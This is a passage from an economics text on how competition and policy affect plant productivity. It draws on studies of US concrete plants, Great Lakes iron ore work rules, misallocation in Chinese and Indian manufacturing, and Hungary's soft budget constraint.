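He assumed that a plant's quality at one census depends on its quality at the previous census plus a surprise, and that owners decide whether to close before they learn the surprise. Controlling for a plant's past record therefore removes any advantage that comes from weaker plants closing. If competition only removed weak plants, survivors in dense markets would have higher quality, but *β* would be zero. A positive *β* means that competition makes plants more productive.

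Backus attributed 3.4 of the 4 percentage points to improvement within plants, 0.3 to the closure of weak plants, and the remaining quarter of a point to better plants having a larger share of sales in denser markets. The last two amounts were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Weak plants closed more often than strong ones, and about a third of all plants disappeared between one census and the next, but Backus found no sign that plants closed more often in denser markets.

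Backus also compared competition's effect on productivity at the top and bottom of the range. If competition worked mainly by closing weak plants, it should raise the bottom and leave the top almost unchanged. He estimated that it raised productivity as much at the 90th percentile as at the 10th, which closures can't easily explain. This comparison does not depend on his assumptions about plant quality. Equal gains at both ends also fit poorly with Syverson's finding that the productivity gap between plants narrows in denser markets. However, Backus's estimates are imprecise enough to allow some narrowing, and the two economists measured density differently.

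The split between improvement and closure is less certain. It assumes that a plant's quality at the last census is the only thing that helps predict its quality at the next one. But if some plants are permanently better than others, a good plant will recover from a bad year. If dense markets admit mostly good plants, more of their plants would recover this way, and Backus's method would attribute the recovery to competition. When he used the two previous censuses to predict quality, his sample shrank to about 1,000 plants. The estimate of *β* fell from 0.046 to 0.029 and was no longer statistically significant, although the estimated effect of closures stayed close to zero.

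It is also unclear what plants in competitive markets do better. They specialized more in concrete and used more hours of managers and other non-production staff for each hour of production work, which made Backus suspect they were better managed. But in a 2010 survey of management practices, he found no link between concrete plants' scores and the competition they faced.

If Backus is right, distance shelters badly run plants and is also part of the reason they are badly run. In the sparse town above, the owner of a plant at the cutoff can charge $47 for concrete that costs $42 to make, and has little reason to find out why it costs so much. The simple model of market shares holds costs fixed, but Backus's results suggest that costs fall when buyers can switch more easily, so a new rival nearby might lead the owner to cut costs instead of closing.

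But neither economist observed how plants respond to new competition. Backus tried following the same plants over time, but competition in their markets changed too little for a usable estimate, so his evidence comes almost entirely from comparing plants in different places. A more direct test would follow producers through a sudden rise in competition, such as the one the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes faced in the 1980s.

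## What foreign competition did to the Great Lakes iron ore mines

In the early 1980s the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes faced foreign competition for the first time in nearly a century. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2005), James Schmitz studied how the mines responded.

### How the mines lost their protection

Mines in Minnesota and Michigan sold nearly all their ore to steel mills between Chicago and Pittsburgh. Iron ore is cheap for its weight, often as little as $10 a ton at the mine, so freight is a large part of its delivered price. Brazil was the leading exporter in the Atlantic and the only serious threat. Because Brazilian producers could also sell in Europe, Chicago was worth their while only if it paid them more after freight. That put a ceiling on what local mines could charge:

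ceiling price in Chicago = price of Brazilian ore in Europe + (freight to Chicago − freight to Europe)

In 1994, the year for which Schmitz had all three figures from one source, Brazilian ore cost $38.03 a ton in Europe, and freight from Brazil was $6.50 a ton to Europe and $24.35 to Chicago. The ceiling, which was the price of Brazilian ore delivered to Chicago, was therefore $55.88 a ton, 47 percent above the European price.

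Local rivals did little to hold costs down. The big steel companies owned most of the mines, and a new mine had to open where the ore was, so it dealt with the same towns and the same union. When Inland Steel opened a mine in Minnesota in the late 1970s, it paid the same taxes and signed essentially the same contract with the United Steelworkers as the other mines. The townships' tax on ore was about 10 percent of its value.

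Demand for steel then collapsed, and steel output in the United States and Canada fell by 43 percent between 1979 and 1982, according to *What Determines Labor Productivity?* (Schmitz 2001), an earlier version of the study. European output fell too, and from 1982 to 1984 the price Brazilian mines received at the dock for ore bound for Europe dropped by more than 25 percent. That lowered the ceiling on ore prices in Chicago. Brazilian pellets, small balls of concentrated ore, would have cost over 20 percent more there than Minnesota pellets in the late 1970s, but over 20 percent less by the early 1980s.

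The distance to Brazil had not changed, but freight costs protected the mines only while ore was expensive in Europe, and the mines had no influence over that price. Minnesota's pellet output halved between 1980 and 1982. Owners mothballed a quarter of the state's mines and temporarily shut the others while they considered closing them for good.

### The work rules

Before the crisis, repair workers made up about half the workforce at many mines. Union contracts strictly separated their work from that of machine operators. A truck driver was not allowed to replace a wiper blade, a fuse or a light bulb, or to help the repair crew when it came. Repair workers were divided into nearly 30 job classifications, each with its own tasks, so a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could easily have done.

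According to *Mining for Missing Links* (Wirtz, 2003), the mines copied the rules from the steel industry, where managers had introduced narrow jobs around 1900 under the influence of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who promoted specialized work. Workers opposed the system at first but later defended it.

Some work rules only add staff. American railroads, for example, kept firemen on diesel locomotives for decades, though there was no coal to shovel, which wasted labour but did not slow the trains. The rules at the mines also left machines idle. While a truck waited for a repairman, neither the truck nor its driver produced anything. Much of the fuel kept burning, because the furnaces that harden pellets run at about 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit and it isn't worth cooling them for a short stop. So the rules reduced the productivity of labour, machinery and materials.

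During the crisis, many miners voluntarily began to ignore the old boundaries between jobs, and new contracts changed the formal rules. Some mines cut their repair classifications from the upper twenties to a handful. They also created a job called equipment tender, a machine operator who could do simple maintenance and repairs. Minntac, the largest Minnesota mine, estimated that it could do without two repair workers for every five operators who became equipment tenders. The union thought the company had understated the job losses.

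Shift changes also became faster. A van used to take each driver from the truck to a fixed meeting point and bring the next driver out, which left the truck idle for perhaps 15 to 30 minutes, or 3 to 6 percent, of an eight-hour shift. Minntac asked for drivers to change over at the truck. The union objected, and an arbitrator sided with the company.

At Minntac, repair work fell from 50–55 percent of all hours to about 28 percent, while total employment halved and output returned to its earlier level. For every 1,000 workers before the crisis, that means the number in repair fell from roughly 525 to 140, and the number in other jobs fell from 475 to 360. About three quarters of the lost jobs were in repair.

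### How much productivity rose

Tons per hour in Minnesota's pellet mines showed little trend in the 1970s, but by 1987 they were more than twice their 1980 level. Labour productivity also doubled across the American and Canadian industries. Materials productivity in Canada rose by almost 60 percent from 1981 to its peak in the mid-1980s. The American data are poorer, but Schmitz estimates a rise of about 25 percent from 1982 to 1987.

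The Canadian figures also show how much of the gain in labour productivity came from using more materials and machinery per worker. Schmitz split output per hour into TFP and the contributions of materials per hour and capital per hour. For 1988, with 1981 set to 1, the result is

1.78 = 1.46 × 1.10 × 1.11

Output per hour rose 78 percent and total factor productivity rose 46 percent, so more fuel, parts and machinery for each remaining worker explain only about a third of the gain in output per hour. The rule changes contributed to that third too, because a truck that spends less time waiting for repairs uses more fuel per hour of labour.

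These gains ended the threat of Brazilian ore in the Great Lakes. But part of the recovery came from the mine workers, whose nominal wages fell significantly, and from the towns, which cut their taxes.

### Closures, technology and investment

Backus had to estimate statistically how much closures added to productivity, but Schmitz could calculate it from records of hours and tons for the eight Minnesota pellet mines. Industry productivity is the average of the mines' tons per hour, weighted by each mine's share of hours. A closure therefore adds

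mine's share of hours × (industry average − mine's productivity)

Closing a mine that has 10 percent of the hours and is 20 percent less productive than average raises the average by only 2 percent. The remaining growth comes from improvement inside the mines that stay open and from shifts of work between them:

| Year | Growth in tons per hour since 1980 | Share from improvement within mines | Share from shifts between mines | Share from closures |
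|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 55% | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| 1987 | 122% | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 1990 | 101% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 1995 | 120% | 101% | −1% | 0% |

Mine closures never accounted for more than 7 percent of the productivity growth. The Butler mine, which shut permanently in 1986, was small and had been about as productive as the average mine in 1980, so losing it barely changed the average. Schmitz did not have data on materials or machinery for each mine, so this calculation covers only labour productivity.

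The mines adopted some minor improvements, such as computers to dispatch trucks, but no major new technology. Investment relative to output was at an all-time low in both countries because owners were unwilling to buy equipment for mines that might not last. The American steel industry did change its technology in the 1980s, raising the share of steel that its integrated mills made by continuous casting from 20 to 67 percent. Yet its labour productivity rose 63 percent from 1980 to 1988, compared with 103 percent in iron ore.

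Skill didn't change much either. Canadian hours worked fell by 46 percent from 1981 to 1990, and labour input adjusted for age and education fell by 43 percent, so the average worker was only about 6 percent more skilled by that measure. The mines also didn't gain by working only their best deposits, since most of the mines that stayed open produced at least as much in the late 1980s as in 1980.

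This leaves work rules as the most likely explanation, and Schmitz found some direct evidence for it. If machines were spending less time waiting, the mines should have saved most on the fuels that burn during a stoppage. Between 1982 and 1987, American ore output rose 45 percent, while furnace fuel use rose about 3 percent and vehicle fuel use fell by more than 15 percent. Use of electricity, which operators can more easily switch off during a stoppage, rose slightly faster than output. But 1982 was the bottom of the slump, when mines running well below capacity were probably wasting fuel for other reasons, so some of this saving would have come with recovery under any work rules.

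The Reserve mine changed its work rules most and also improved most. It closed and then reopened in 1990 without a union, and a few years later its labour productivity was four times its 1980 level, while no other mine's had more than tripled. Schmitz could not rank the unionized mines by how much they changed their rules, because many of the changes were informal. Wirtz reports that Schmitz was unwilling to put a number on how much of the total gain came from work rules.

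### Threatened and unthreatened mines

Because one industry's recovery could be a coincidence, *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity* (Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, 2002) compares iron ore producers around the world. Steel production fell by about a third in the Atlantic Basin but very little in the Pacific Basin. Ore is expensive to ship, so the slump hurt mines near the Atlantic far more. Most Atlantic producers doubled their labour productivity, while Pacific producers gained little.

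*Threats to Industry Survival and Labor Productivity* (Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, 2000) compared mines across countries and found that labour productivity typically rose by 50 to 100 percent over the decade where mines faced a large threat of closure, and by little or nothing where they faced none. The chart in the Minneapolis Fed's *A Striking Relationship* puts the United States, Canada, France, Sweden and South Africa in the threatened group and Australia, India and Brazil in the unthreatened group.

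Brazil is the most informative comparison because it sells into the Atlantic. Its mines' productivity did not rise in the 1980s, which suggests that falling steel demand alone did not force mines to improve. Brazilian mines could take business from others because they had low costs and good ore. The pressure on a mine depended on its costs as well as its location.

Eight countries are a small sample, and countries with high-cost mines may also have had more waste to cut. But the comparison rules out a worldwide improvement in mining methods as the explanation, because such an improvement would have reached Australia and Brazil too.

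### Why the rules lasted

The mines and their workers could have dropped the wasteful rules in 1970 and shared the savings. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2018) models why they didn't. Before Brazilian ore arrived, the mines earned more than they needed to stay open, and the companies and the union divided this surplus by bargaining. The model uses Nash bargaining, in which the two sides choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. If they have equal bargaining power and can divide money freely, they split the surplus in half.

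The union in the model values membership as well as pay. Bridgman (2015), who developed a similar model, writes that in both models unions that care about employment use work rules to extract surplus. Rules that require extra workers turn part of the surplus into jobs.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A mine can dig a million tons a year with 500 workers. Fuel, machinery and other costs are $30 million, and workers could earn $30,000 elsewhere, so without surplus staff the ore costs $45 a ton. The mine charges as much as foreign ore would cost on delivery. The company and union split the surplus equally, and the union takes its half entirely as extra jobs at $30,000 each:

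| Price of foreign ore, delivered | Surplus | Extra jobs | Tons per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $15 million | 250 | 1,333 |
| $51 | $6 million | 100 | 1,667 |
| $45 | none | 0 | 2,000 |
| $40 | loss of $5 million | mine closes | – |

As foreign ore gets cheaper, the surplus shrinks and the extra jobs disappear. Output per worker rises by 50% between the first and third rows, without new machines or new skills.

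Bridgman notes that Greenwood and Weiss concentrated on matching the size of the changes in the iron ore case. Reproducing the episode a model was built for shows that its mechanism could have been strong enough to cause changes of that size, but predicting a different episode would be stronger evidence.

Schmitz had already objected to a similar explanation, in which workers took part of their reward as idle time. He argued that workers who wanted only idle time had no reason to idle the machines too, because the wasted fuel and equipment benefited nobody. One possible reply is that a rule creates a job most reliably when the mine cannot run without the extra worker. If a machine has to wait for a repairman, the company must keep repairmen, whereas it could more easily break a promise to employ 250 unnecessary people.

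Schmitz thought the groups might have been unable to agree on how to divide the savings, or to trust each other to keep a deal. The towns could also have raised their tax once the mines became more profitable. He developed this last idea in the earlier version of his study, from work by Gary Becker and by Alchian and Reuben Kessel. If others can tax or regulate away a monopoly's profit, the people inside it have a reason to take more of their gains in forms that are hard to tax, such as easier work or jobs for family and friends.

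### Other shocks, other results

New owners can end wasteful rules even when competition does not force them to. Robe River, an Australian iron ore mine, was in no danger when its new owners replaced the senior managers and abolished restrictive practices on July 31, 1986. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut for part of the year, but management won on most points within months. Over the next five years output rose about 75 percent and labour productivity tripled, implying that hours worked fell by about 40 percent. Much of the detail comes from the general manager who led the change, who had an interest in calling it a success. No other Australian mine tried the same for many years, so the savings were apparently not enough to persuade most owners to risk a similar dispute.

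The crisis of the 1980s spared Brazil's mines, but they changed after the government sold its iron ore companies in the 1990s. Schmitz and Arilton Teixeira (2008), in *Privatization's Impact on Private Productivity*, found that labour productivity rose dramatically at the former state companies and also at the private mines that had operated beside them. The private mines had not changed owners, so they probably improved because their main rivals had become harder to compete with. Inefficient state companies can therefore protect their private competitors from pressure to improve.

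Chile's opening to trade had a different result. The government cut tariffs, which had often exceeded 100 percent in 1974, to a uniform 10 percent by 1979. In *Trade Liberalization, Exit, and Productivity Improvements*, Nina Pavcnik (2002) followed Chilean manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1986. Average productivity, weighted by plants' output, rose 19.3 percent. Of this, 6.6 points came from a rise in the unweighted average across plants, and 12.7 from more productive plants producing a larger share of output. About a third of the plants open in 1979 had closed by 1986, and these were about 8 percent less productive than the plants that stayed open.

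The simple average also rises when weak plants close, so even the 6.6 points are not all improvement within plants. Pavcnik did find some improvement, with plants that competed with imports becoming 3 to 10 percent more productive relative to plants whose products were not traded. A severe recession in 1982 and 1983 also closed plants, so it is hard to say how many closed because of trade.

### When a shock brings reform and when it brings closure

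In the invented example, the mine survives if foreign ore costs at least $45 a ton, which is what the mine's own ore costs without surplus staff. Reform therefore first requires that the waste be larger than the fall in price. The people involved must also be able to remove the waste. Miners can agree to change a light bulb, but they can't enrich poor ore or enlarge a small plant by agreement. An organization that already runs as well as its size and location allow has no waste to cut when a cheaper rival arrives, so it closes.

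The threat also has to be credible to everyone whose consent is needed. Minnesota's miners could see that whole mines had stopped. Carmakers also faced more foreign competition in those years, but restrictive rules lasted longest in plants that made large cars and trucks, where imports were less of a threat. Schmitz observed that the big American railroads had hardly loosened their rules despite deregulation, and concluded that competition had not increased much for them. That reasoning is circular unless someone measures the competition separately, because one could say of any industry that fails to reform that it faced too little pressure.

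The Great Lakes mines also had time to reorganize, because steel companies and other large firms owned them and could shut one for months, then reopen it under a new contract. A small firm that lives on its own earnings may run out of money before it finishes reorganizing. But even owners who can wait will close some mines if the market shrinks enough. Butler, for example, closed for good after raising its productivity.

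Closures also raise an industry's productivity more when its producers differ. The Minnesota mines dug similar ore under similar contracts, so replacing one with another would have gained little. Chile's plants were more varied, and the better ones could take over the customers of the worse ones.

Reform can also stop as soon as the danger passes. The National mine in Minnesota survived the 1980s with some of its old rules still in place. In 1993 it was again close to shutting, and new owners bought it on condition that the rules change. Productivity surged within a year. The industry analyst Peter Kakela attributes the gain mostly to staff cuts and higher expectations of the remaining workers.

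## Policies that keep low-productivity manufacturers alive in India and China

Distance protected the Great Lakes mines by accident, but governments also protect weak producers on purpose, sometimes by holding back strong ones. For decades India barred large firms from making hundreds of products. State-owned firms in China are widely thought to have borrowed more cheaply than their private competitors. Economists call the result misallocation, meaning that total output would rise if capital and labour moved from less productive firms to more productive ones. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) estimated how much output the two countries' factories lost this way.

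### Why revenue productivity should be equal

In their model, each firm in an industry makes its own version of the product and sets its own price. A firm that makes goods cheaply expands, but it has to cut its price to sell more. It stops expanding when another worker or machine would bring in no more than it costs. If all firms pay the same wage and interest rate, they all stop at the same revenue per unit of input. Firms can therefore differ greatly in physical productivity (TFPQ) and still have the same revenue productivity (TFPR).

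If their revenue productivity differs, something is changing what firms pay for inputs or what they keep of their sales. Hsieh and Klenow describe these distortions with two numbers. The first, *τ*Y, is the share of revenue a firm loses to a tax or restriction, and is negative for a subsidy. The other, *τ*K, is the extra cost of capital to the firm, and is negative for a cheap loan. If *α* is the share of capital in production, then

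TFPR is proportional to (1 + *τ*K)^*α* / (1 − *τ*Y)

A firm that pays a 20 percent tax on its revenue has 25 percent higher revenue productivity (TFPR) than an untaxed firm (1 / 0.8), because it stops growing while its price is still high. If capital's share is half, a firm that gets capital at half the normal cost has 29 percent lower TFPR.

Suppose labour is the only input, firm A makes two units per worker, firm B makes one, and the two firms share 90 workers. The government takes a third of A's revenue and uses the money to raise B's revenue by a third.

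| | A, no tax | B, no subsidy | A, taxed | B, subsidized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 72 | 18 | 30 | 60 |
| Units made | 144 | 18 | 60 | 60 |
| Price | $1.12 | $2.24 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| Revenue per worker | $2.24 | $2.24 | $2.83 | $1.41 |
| Revenue per worker after tax or subsidy | $2.24 | $2.24 | $1.89 | $1.89 |

Neither firm has a reason to change under the subsidy, because both keep $1.89 per worker. But the less efficient firm now employs two thirds of the workers, and the industry's total output is worth $170 instead of $201. Hsieh and Klenow's formula gives the same loss from the firms' productivities alone:

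industry TFP = [ Σ (*A*ᵢ × *T* / *T*ᵢ)^(*σ* − 1) ]^(1 / (*σ* − 1))

Here *A*ᵢ is a firm's physical productivity, *T*ᵢ is its revenue productivity, *T* is the industry's average revenue productivity, and *σ* is the substitutability of the firms' products, which is 3 in the example. Without gaps in revenue productivity between firms, industry TFP is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24 per worker. With the gaps, it is √(1.33² + 1.33²), or 1.89, which is 16 percent lower. When the logs of both kinds of productivity follow a bell curve, the loss in log TFP is *σ*/2 times the variance of log revenue productivity, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the loss.

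Without its subsidy, B would shrink from 60 workers to 18 but would not close, because the model has no fixed costs that could force it out. Hsieh and Klenow left the effect of distortions on entry and closure to later research, so their estimates concern how large weak firms are more than whether they survive.

### The size of the gaps

Hsieh and Klenow used yearly surveys of about 40,000 Indian plants from 1987 to 1994 and of 100,000 to 200,000 Chinese firms from 1998 to 2005. The American data came from censuses between 1977 and 1997. Revenue productivity at the 90th percentile was 5.0 times that at the 10th in India, 4.9 times in China and 3.3 times in the United States. The American ratio is well above Syverson's ratio of 1.92, partly because Hsieh and Klenow measured output as value added.

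American plants also misreport figures and take time to adjust, so nobody would expect a country to close its gaps completely. Hsieh and Klenow therefore asked how much China and India would gain if their gaps shrank to the American size:

| | TFP gain from closing all gaps | TFP gain from matching the United States in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1998 | 115% | 50% |
| China, 2005 | 87% | 30% |
| India, 1987 | 100% | 40% |
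| India, 1994 | 128% | 59% |
| United States, 1997 | 43% | – |

For China in 1998, the second figure is 2.15 divided by 1.43. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009) summarizes the results as TFP gains of 30 to 50 percent for China and 40 to 60 percent for India. An earlier draft, Hsieh and Klenow (2007), gave 25 to 40 percent and 50 to 60 percent, so Hsieh and Klenow's choices about data and method moved the estimates by up to ten points. On the later figures, misallocation would explain about half of the TFP gap between Chinese and American manufacturing and a third of the gap between Indian and American manufacturing. Klenow (2022) still used these shares in lecture slides.

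The estimates depend heavily on *σ*, which measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. Hsieh and Klenow set it to 3, the low end of the usual range. Raising it to 5 increases the estimated gain from closing all gaps in India in 1994 from 128 to 230 percent, because a productive firm can then attract many more customers without cutting its price much.

They also calculate that about 45 percent of Indian plants would shrink by more than half if revenue productivity were equal within each industry, compared with 33 percent of Chinese and 18 percent of American plants. Some of these oversized plants are large firms that the state favours.

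### Rules on size, licences and credit

India began reserving products for small firms in 1967, and the list grew from 47 products to more than 1,000 by 1996. Martin, Nataraj and Harrison (2017), in *In With the Big, Out With the Small*, explain that the government hoped small, labour-intensive firms would employ the country's surplus workers. A firm counted as small if its plant and machinery had cost less than a set limit, 10 million rupees by 1999. Large firms that already made a reserved product could maintain their existing output, but could expand only if they exported most of their production. Small firms that outgrew the limit faced similar restrictions, so even well-run ones had a reason to stay small.

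Hsieh and Klenow found wider gaps in revenue productivity in industries where reserved products made up more of the output. India also required firms in many industries to get a licence. It ended this requirement in 1985 for industries producing about 40 percent of manufacturing value added, and in 1991 for industries producing another 42 percent. In the industries freed in 1991, plants whose efficiency was rising fast could apparently get more workers and machines sooner than before. But after licensing ended, the gaps widened in industries where size limits remained and narrowed slightly, perhaps by chance, in those without such limits. Removing one restriction may do little while another still prevents good firms from growing.

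Labour law also depended on size. Before the recent reform, an establishment with 100 or more workers needed government permission to lay people off or close. A rule like this protects weak plants by delaying their closure, and it gives good plants a reason to stop hiring at 99. However, Hsieh and Klenow found no significant link between the gaps and how strictly an industry's states regulated labour.

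For China, they illustrate the effect of credit with two firms that use the same technology. One has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state-owned bank, while the other pays high rates to informal lenders. The connected firm buys machines that earn little, and the other firm goes without machines that would earn much more.

The evidence that cheap loans protect low-productivity manufacturers in China is indirect. State-owned plants had revenue productivity (TFPR) about a third below that of private Chinese plants (Hsieh and Klenow give the log difference, 0.41). Cheap loans would produce this gap, but so would direct subsidies or surplus staff. Removing only the distortions to capital would have raised Chinese total factor productivity by 60 percent in 2005, compared with 24 percent for labour distortions. This fits the credit explanation, but plants' accounts often value machinery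 poorly, so some of the distortion may be measurement error.

Productivity gaps between plants in China narrowed as state ownership declined. State-owned plants fell from 29 percent of all plants in 1998 to 8 percent in 2005. Those that remained caught up somewhat with private plants, partly because the least productive state plants had closed. Hsieh and Klenow attribute 39 percent of China's improvement over these years to the shrinking gap between state and other plants.

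### What happened when India ended reservation

India opened its economy to imports in 1991 but kept its list of products reserved for small firms, so these firms had to compete with foreign factories while large Indian firms stayed shut out. Officials also worried that the few large firms allowed to keep making these products could charge monopoly prices, and that small workshops could no longer make many of the products well. The government began removing products from the list in 1997, removed most of them between 2002 and 2008, and removed the last in 2015.

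Martin and her co-authors followed registered manufacturing plants from 2000 to 2007, comparing those whose products had come off the list with those whose products were still on it or had never been. Among existing producers, those below the investment limit cut both employment and output by nearly 6 percent, and the smallest and oldest shrank most. Those that had already exceeded the limit increased both by 4 to 5 percent. Investment rose most among plants just under the limit, which suggests the rule had been holding them back.

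Plants that moved into a product after it left the list gained more. Their output rose by 26 percent and their employment by about 8 percent, so output per worker rose by nearly 20 percent. Even new producers small enough to have entered earlier grew quickly. They may have stayed out before because the limit would have stopped their growth.

If officials removed products from the list because their markets were already growing, the reform would look more effective than it was. Martin and her co-authors found no unusual growth in the years before a product left the list. They also assigned removal dates to randomly chosen products 100 times, and these made-up reforms rarely had a significant effect.

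Total registered manufacturing employment also rose by about 6 percent in a district with average exposure to the reform, with no clear sign that it had pushed workers into unregistered workshops.

These results support the claim that reservation kept small plants larger than they would otherwise have been. They are weaker evidence about survival, because the study did not measure closures. Its productivity results are also mixed. Across all plants making a product removed from the list, employment rose about 50 percent, capital 45 percent and output only 35 percent, so output per worker fell. New competition may have cut prices by more than the official price index recorded, which would make output growth look too small. Plants in the newly opened markets may also have taken on workers faster than they learned to use them.

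### India's new labour codes

India has also raised the number of workers at which an establishment needs permission for layoffs or closure, from 100 to 300, according to Mondaq's *Ministry Of Labour And Employment Notifies And Enforces Four New Labour Codes*. The change is part of four new labour codes that replace 29 national laws and took effect on November 21, 2025.

How soon this matters depends on the states, because both they and the national government have to issue detailed rules before the codes can work nationwide (Financial Express, *Centre notifies rules for four labour codes*). The national government issued its rules in May 2026. Three of the four sets apply mainly to state-owned companies and to sectors the national government regulates itself, such as banking, telecommunications, mines and major ports (Surabhi 2026, *The Centre has notified the rules under the four Labour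 Codes*). Most private factories therefore depend on state rules, which the states had not yet finalized that month (Outlook Business, *India Moves Closer to Labour Code Implementation With Wage, IR Rules Notified*).

*10 months of new labour codes* (Business Today, late September 2026) describes companies rethinking pay structures, overtime and contract labour. It is too early to know whether more factories have grown past 100 workers or more weak ones have closed. The national rules also make layoffs slightly more expensive, since an employer must pay 15 days' wages for each laid-off worker into a retraining fund.

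### Objections to the model

Hsieh and Klenow treat any gap in revenue productivity as a distortion, which is valid only if a firm with 10 percent lower costs charges 10 percent less. That condition can fail, as Syverson's model of concrete plants shows. In the sparse town, a plant with costs of $30 a yard charges $41, while a plant with costs of $42 charges $47. The first plant earns $1.37 per dollar of cost and the second $1.12, a gap of 22 percent without any tax, subsidy or size limit. Hsieh and Klenow's method would classify the more efficient plant as held back by some policy, although it just has a higher margin.

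John Haltiwanger, Robert Kulick and Syverson developed this objection in *Misallocation Measures* (2018), arguing that revenue productivity is equal across undistorted firms only under one special set of assumptions about costs and demand. When those assumptions fail, a gap may just reflect a popular product, or a plant whose costs change as it expands. The assumptions did not hold when they tested them on plants whose prices and quantities they could observe separately. The method may therefore be most likely to find a distortion where a firm is better than its rivals.

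Hsieh and Klenow's main defence is the comparison with the United States, because anything that widens the gaps between plants equally in every country cancels out. They also checked whether some ordinary causes might be stronger in China and India. If large plants charged higher margins, revenue productivity should rise with plant size everywhere. It did in India and mostly did in China, but if anything it fell with size in the United States. If the gaps arose because plants were slow to adjust their workforce and machinery to changing conditions, they should be widest in the country whose plants expanded and shrank most. Plants did so most in the United States, which had the narrowest gaps. These checks make it harder to attribute the difference between countries to ordinary causes, though they do not show that policy causes it. The defence also requires the three countries' data to be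 equally reliable.

### Errors in the data

*Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (Bils, Klenow and Ruane, 2020) shows how to detect some of the errors from plants' growth. Suppose a plant has true revenue of $100 and inputs of $100, but overstates its revenue by $50 every year, so its revenue productivity appears to be 1.5. If its true revenue and inputs both grow by 10 percent, its reported revenue rises only from $150 to $160, or 6.7 percent. A plant that really earned $150 on the same inputs would report growth of 10 percent. So if reported revenue grows more slowly than inputs among plants with high measured revenue productivity, many of those high measurements are probably due to errors.

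Bils and colleagues applied this test to Indian plants from 1985 to 2013 and American plants from 1978 to 2013. The correction lowered the estimated potential gains from reallocation by 20 percent in India and 60 percent in the United States. In the uncorrected data, American manufacturing appeared to fall from about three fifths of its potential output to a third, ending the period below India's share. After the correction, it averaged more than two thirds of its potential, with a modest decline, and better allocation made it 10 to 50 percent more productive relative to India in all but one year.

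The correction weakens any claim about the absolute size of the gains, but it supports the claim that India's allocation is worse. The correction may also be too small, because the method detects errors of a fixed amount, such as the extra $50, but misses errors proportional to a plant's size, such as always reporting 20 percent too much. The method also assumes that errors are unrelated to true differences between plants.

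According to Bils and colleagues, Martin Rotemberg and Kirk White argue that the handling of missing survey answers could explain why resources look better allocated among American plants than Indian ones. The US Census Bureau fills in missing answers with estimates that make plants look more alike, while India's statistical office perhaps does not. If this matters more than misreporting, the American benchmark is too low and India's potential gains are overstated. Misreporting has the opposite effect because it makes the differences between American plants look too wide. The size of India's disadvantage therefore depends on which error is larger, which may change from year to year.

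### How much policy explains

Even if the gaps in revenue productivity are real, the policies that Hsieh and Klenow could identify explain little of them. A plant's ownership, age, size and region together account for less than 5 percent of the variation within Indian industries and about 10 percent in China. Policies could matter more than this, because these categories would miss a licence or loan that favours one private firm over another of the same size in the same state.

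In a 2014 simulation cited by Martin and colleagues, García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas predicted that ending reservation would raise Indian manufacturing output per worker by nearly 7 percent. That is a large effect for one rule, but far less than the 40 to 60 percent that Hsieh and Klenow attributed to all distortions together.

A plant with about 2.7 times lower physical productivity than an otherwise similar plant was more likely to close, by 5.0 percentage points in China, 3.9 in the United States and 2.7 in India. The pressure on unproductive plants to close thus appears to have been weakest in India, where licensing, size limits and labour law gave them some protection. However, Hsieh and Klenow point out that lower-quality Indian data would produce the same pattern. China had the most state-owned plants, but its figure is the highest, partly because its government was closing so many of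 them.

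## Why loss-making state enterprises were not closed

China's government closed many of its weakest state plants in the years that Hsieh and Klenow studied, but before then socialist governments had closed hardly any. Hungary is the best-known case because the Hungarian economist János Kornai drew on it for his theory of the soft budget constraint, first set out in 1976. A state enterprise there could keep spending more than it earned because some part of the state would pay the difference. Kornai reports in *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System* that an average of only 26 enterprises a year shut down in Hungary between 1976 and 1982, many of them for non-financial reasons.

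Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, measures how soft a budget constraint is by the probability, in the managers' own minds, that someone else will cover their excess spending. If *p* is that probability, then

loss the enterprise expects to bear = (1 − *p*) × total loss

Suppose managers could prevent a loss of 1 million forints by spending 200,000 on better stock control. They would do it if they had no hope of rescue. If they think a rescue is 90 percent likely, their expected loss is only 100,000, so the stock control isn't worth the money. In a later study with the same title, Kornai (2014) argues that single bailouts do not create this problem, which develops only when enterprises come to count on them.

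### What the expectation of rescue did to enterprises

In 1968 Hungary gave its enterprises more freedom and made profit a measure of their success. But the state taxed away much of what the profitable ones earned and gave the others subsidies and tax reductions. Kornai and Ágnes Matits compared state enterprises' profits before these taxes and subsidies with their profits after them. They found that the two were only weakly related, so an enterprise's final profit depended more on how the authorities treated it than on how well it had done.

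An invented rule shows why this weakens the incentive to improve. Suppose the ministry wants every enterprise to earn about 20 million forints, and removes four fifths of any difference from that target:

final profit = 20 + 0.2 × (original profit − 20)

After taxes and subsidies, an enterprise that earns 100 million is left with 36 million, and one that loses 40 million is left with a profit of 8 million. If the second enterprise cuts its costs by 10 million, it keeps only 2 million of the saving. If its director instead persuades the ministry to add a special grant of 10 million, it keeps all 10, so the director has more reason to lobby the ministry than to cut costs.

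Kornai compares state support for loss-making enterprises to insurance that covers every loss in full. Policyholders who bear none of the damage take less care to prevent it, a problem insurers call moral hazard.

Soft budgets also contributed to the shortages that socialist economies were known for. The economist Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint*, explains that enterprises certain of survival demanded more and more inputs and barely reacted to prices. If the price of steel doubles, a firm that can pass the bill to the state orders as much as before, whereas one that has to cover its own costs looks for ways to use less. When most buyers can pass on the bill, higher prices do not reduce demand to what the mills can supply, and enterprises have to wait for their steel or hoard it.

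A shortage also protects bad producers because buyers who have waited months for steel will not reject it for being late or poorly made. In the model of market shares, this means buyers' responsiveness *k* is close to zero, so even an enterprise with very high costs would lose almost no customers.

### Why a funder finishes what it would not have started

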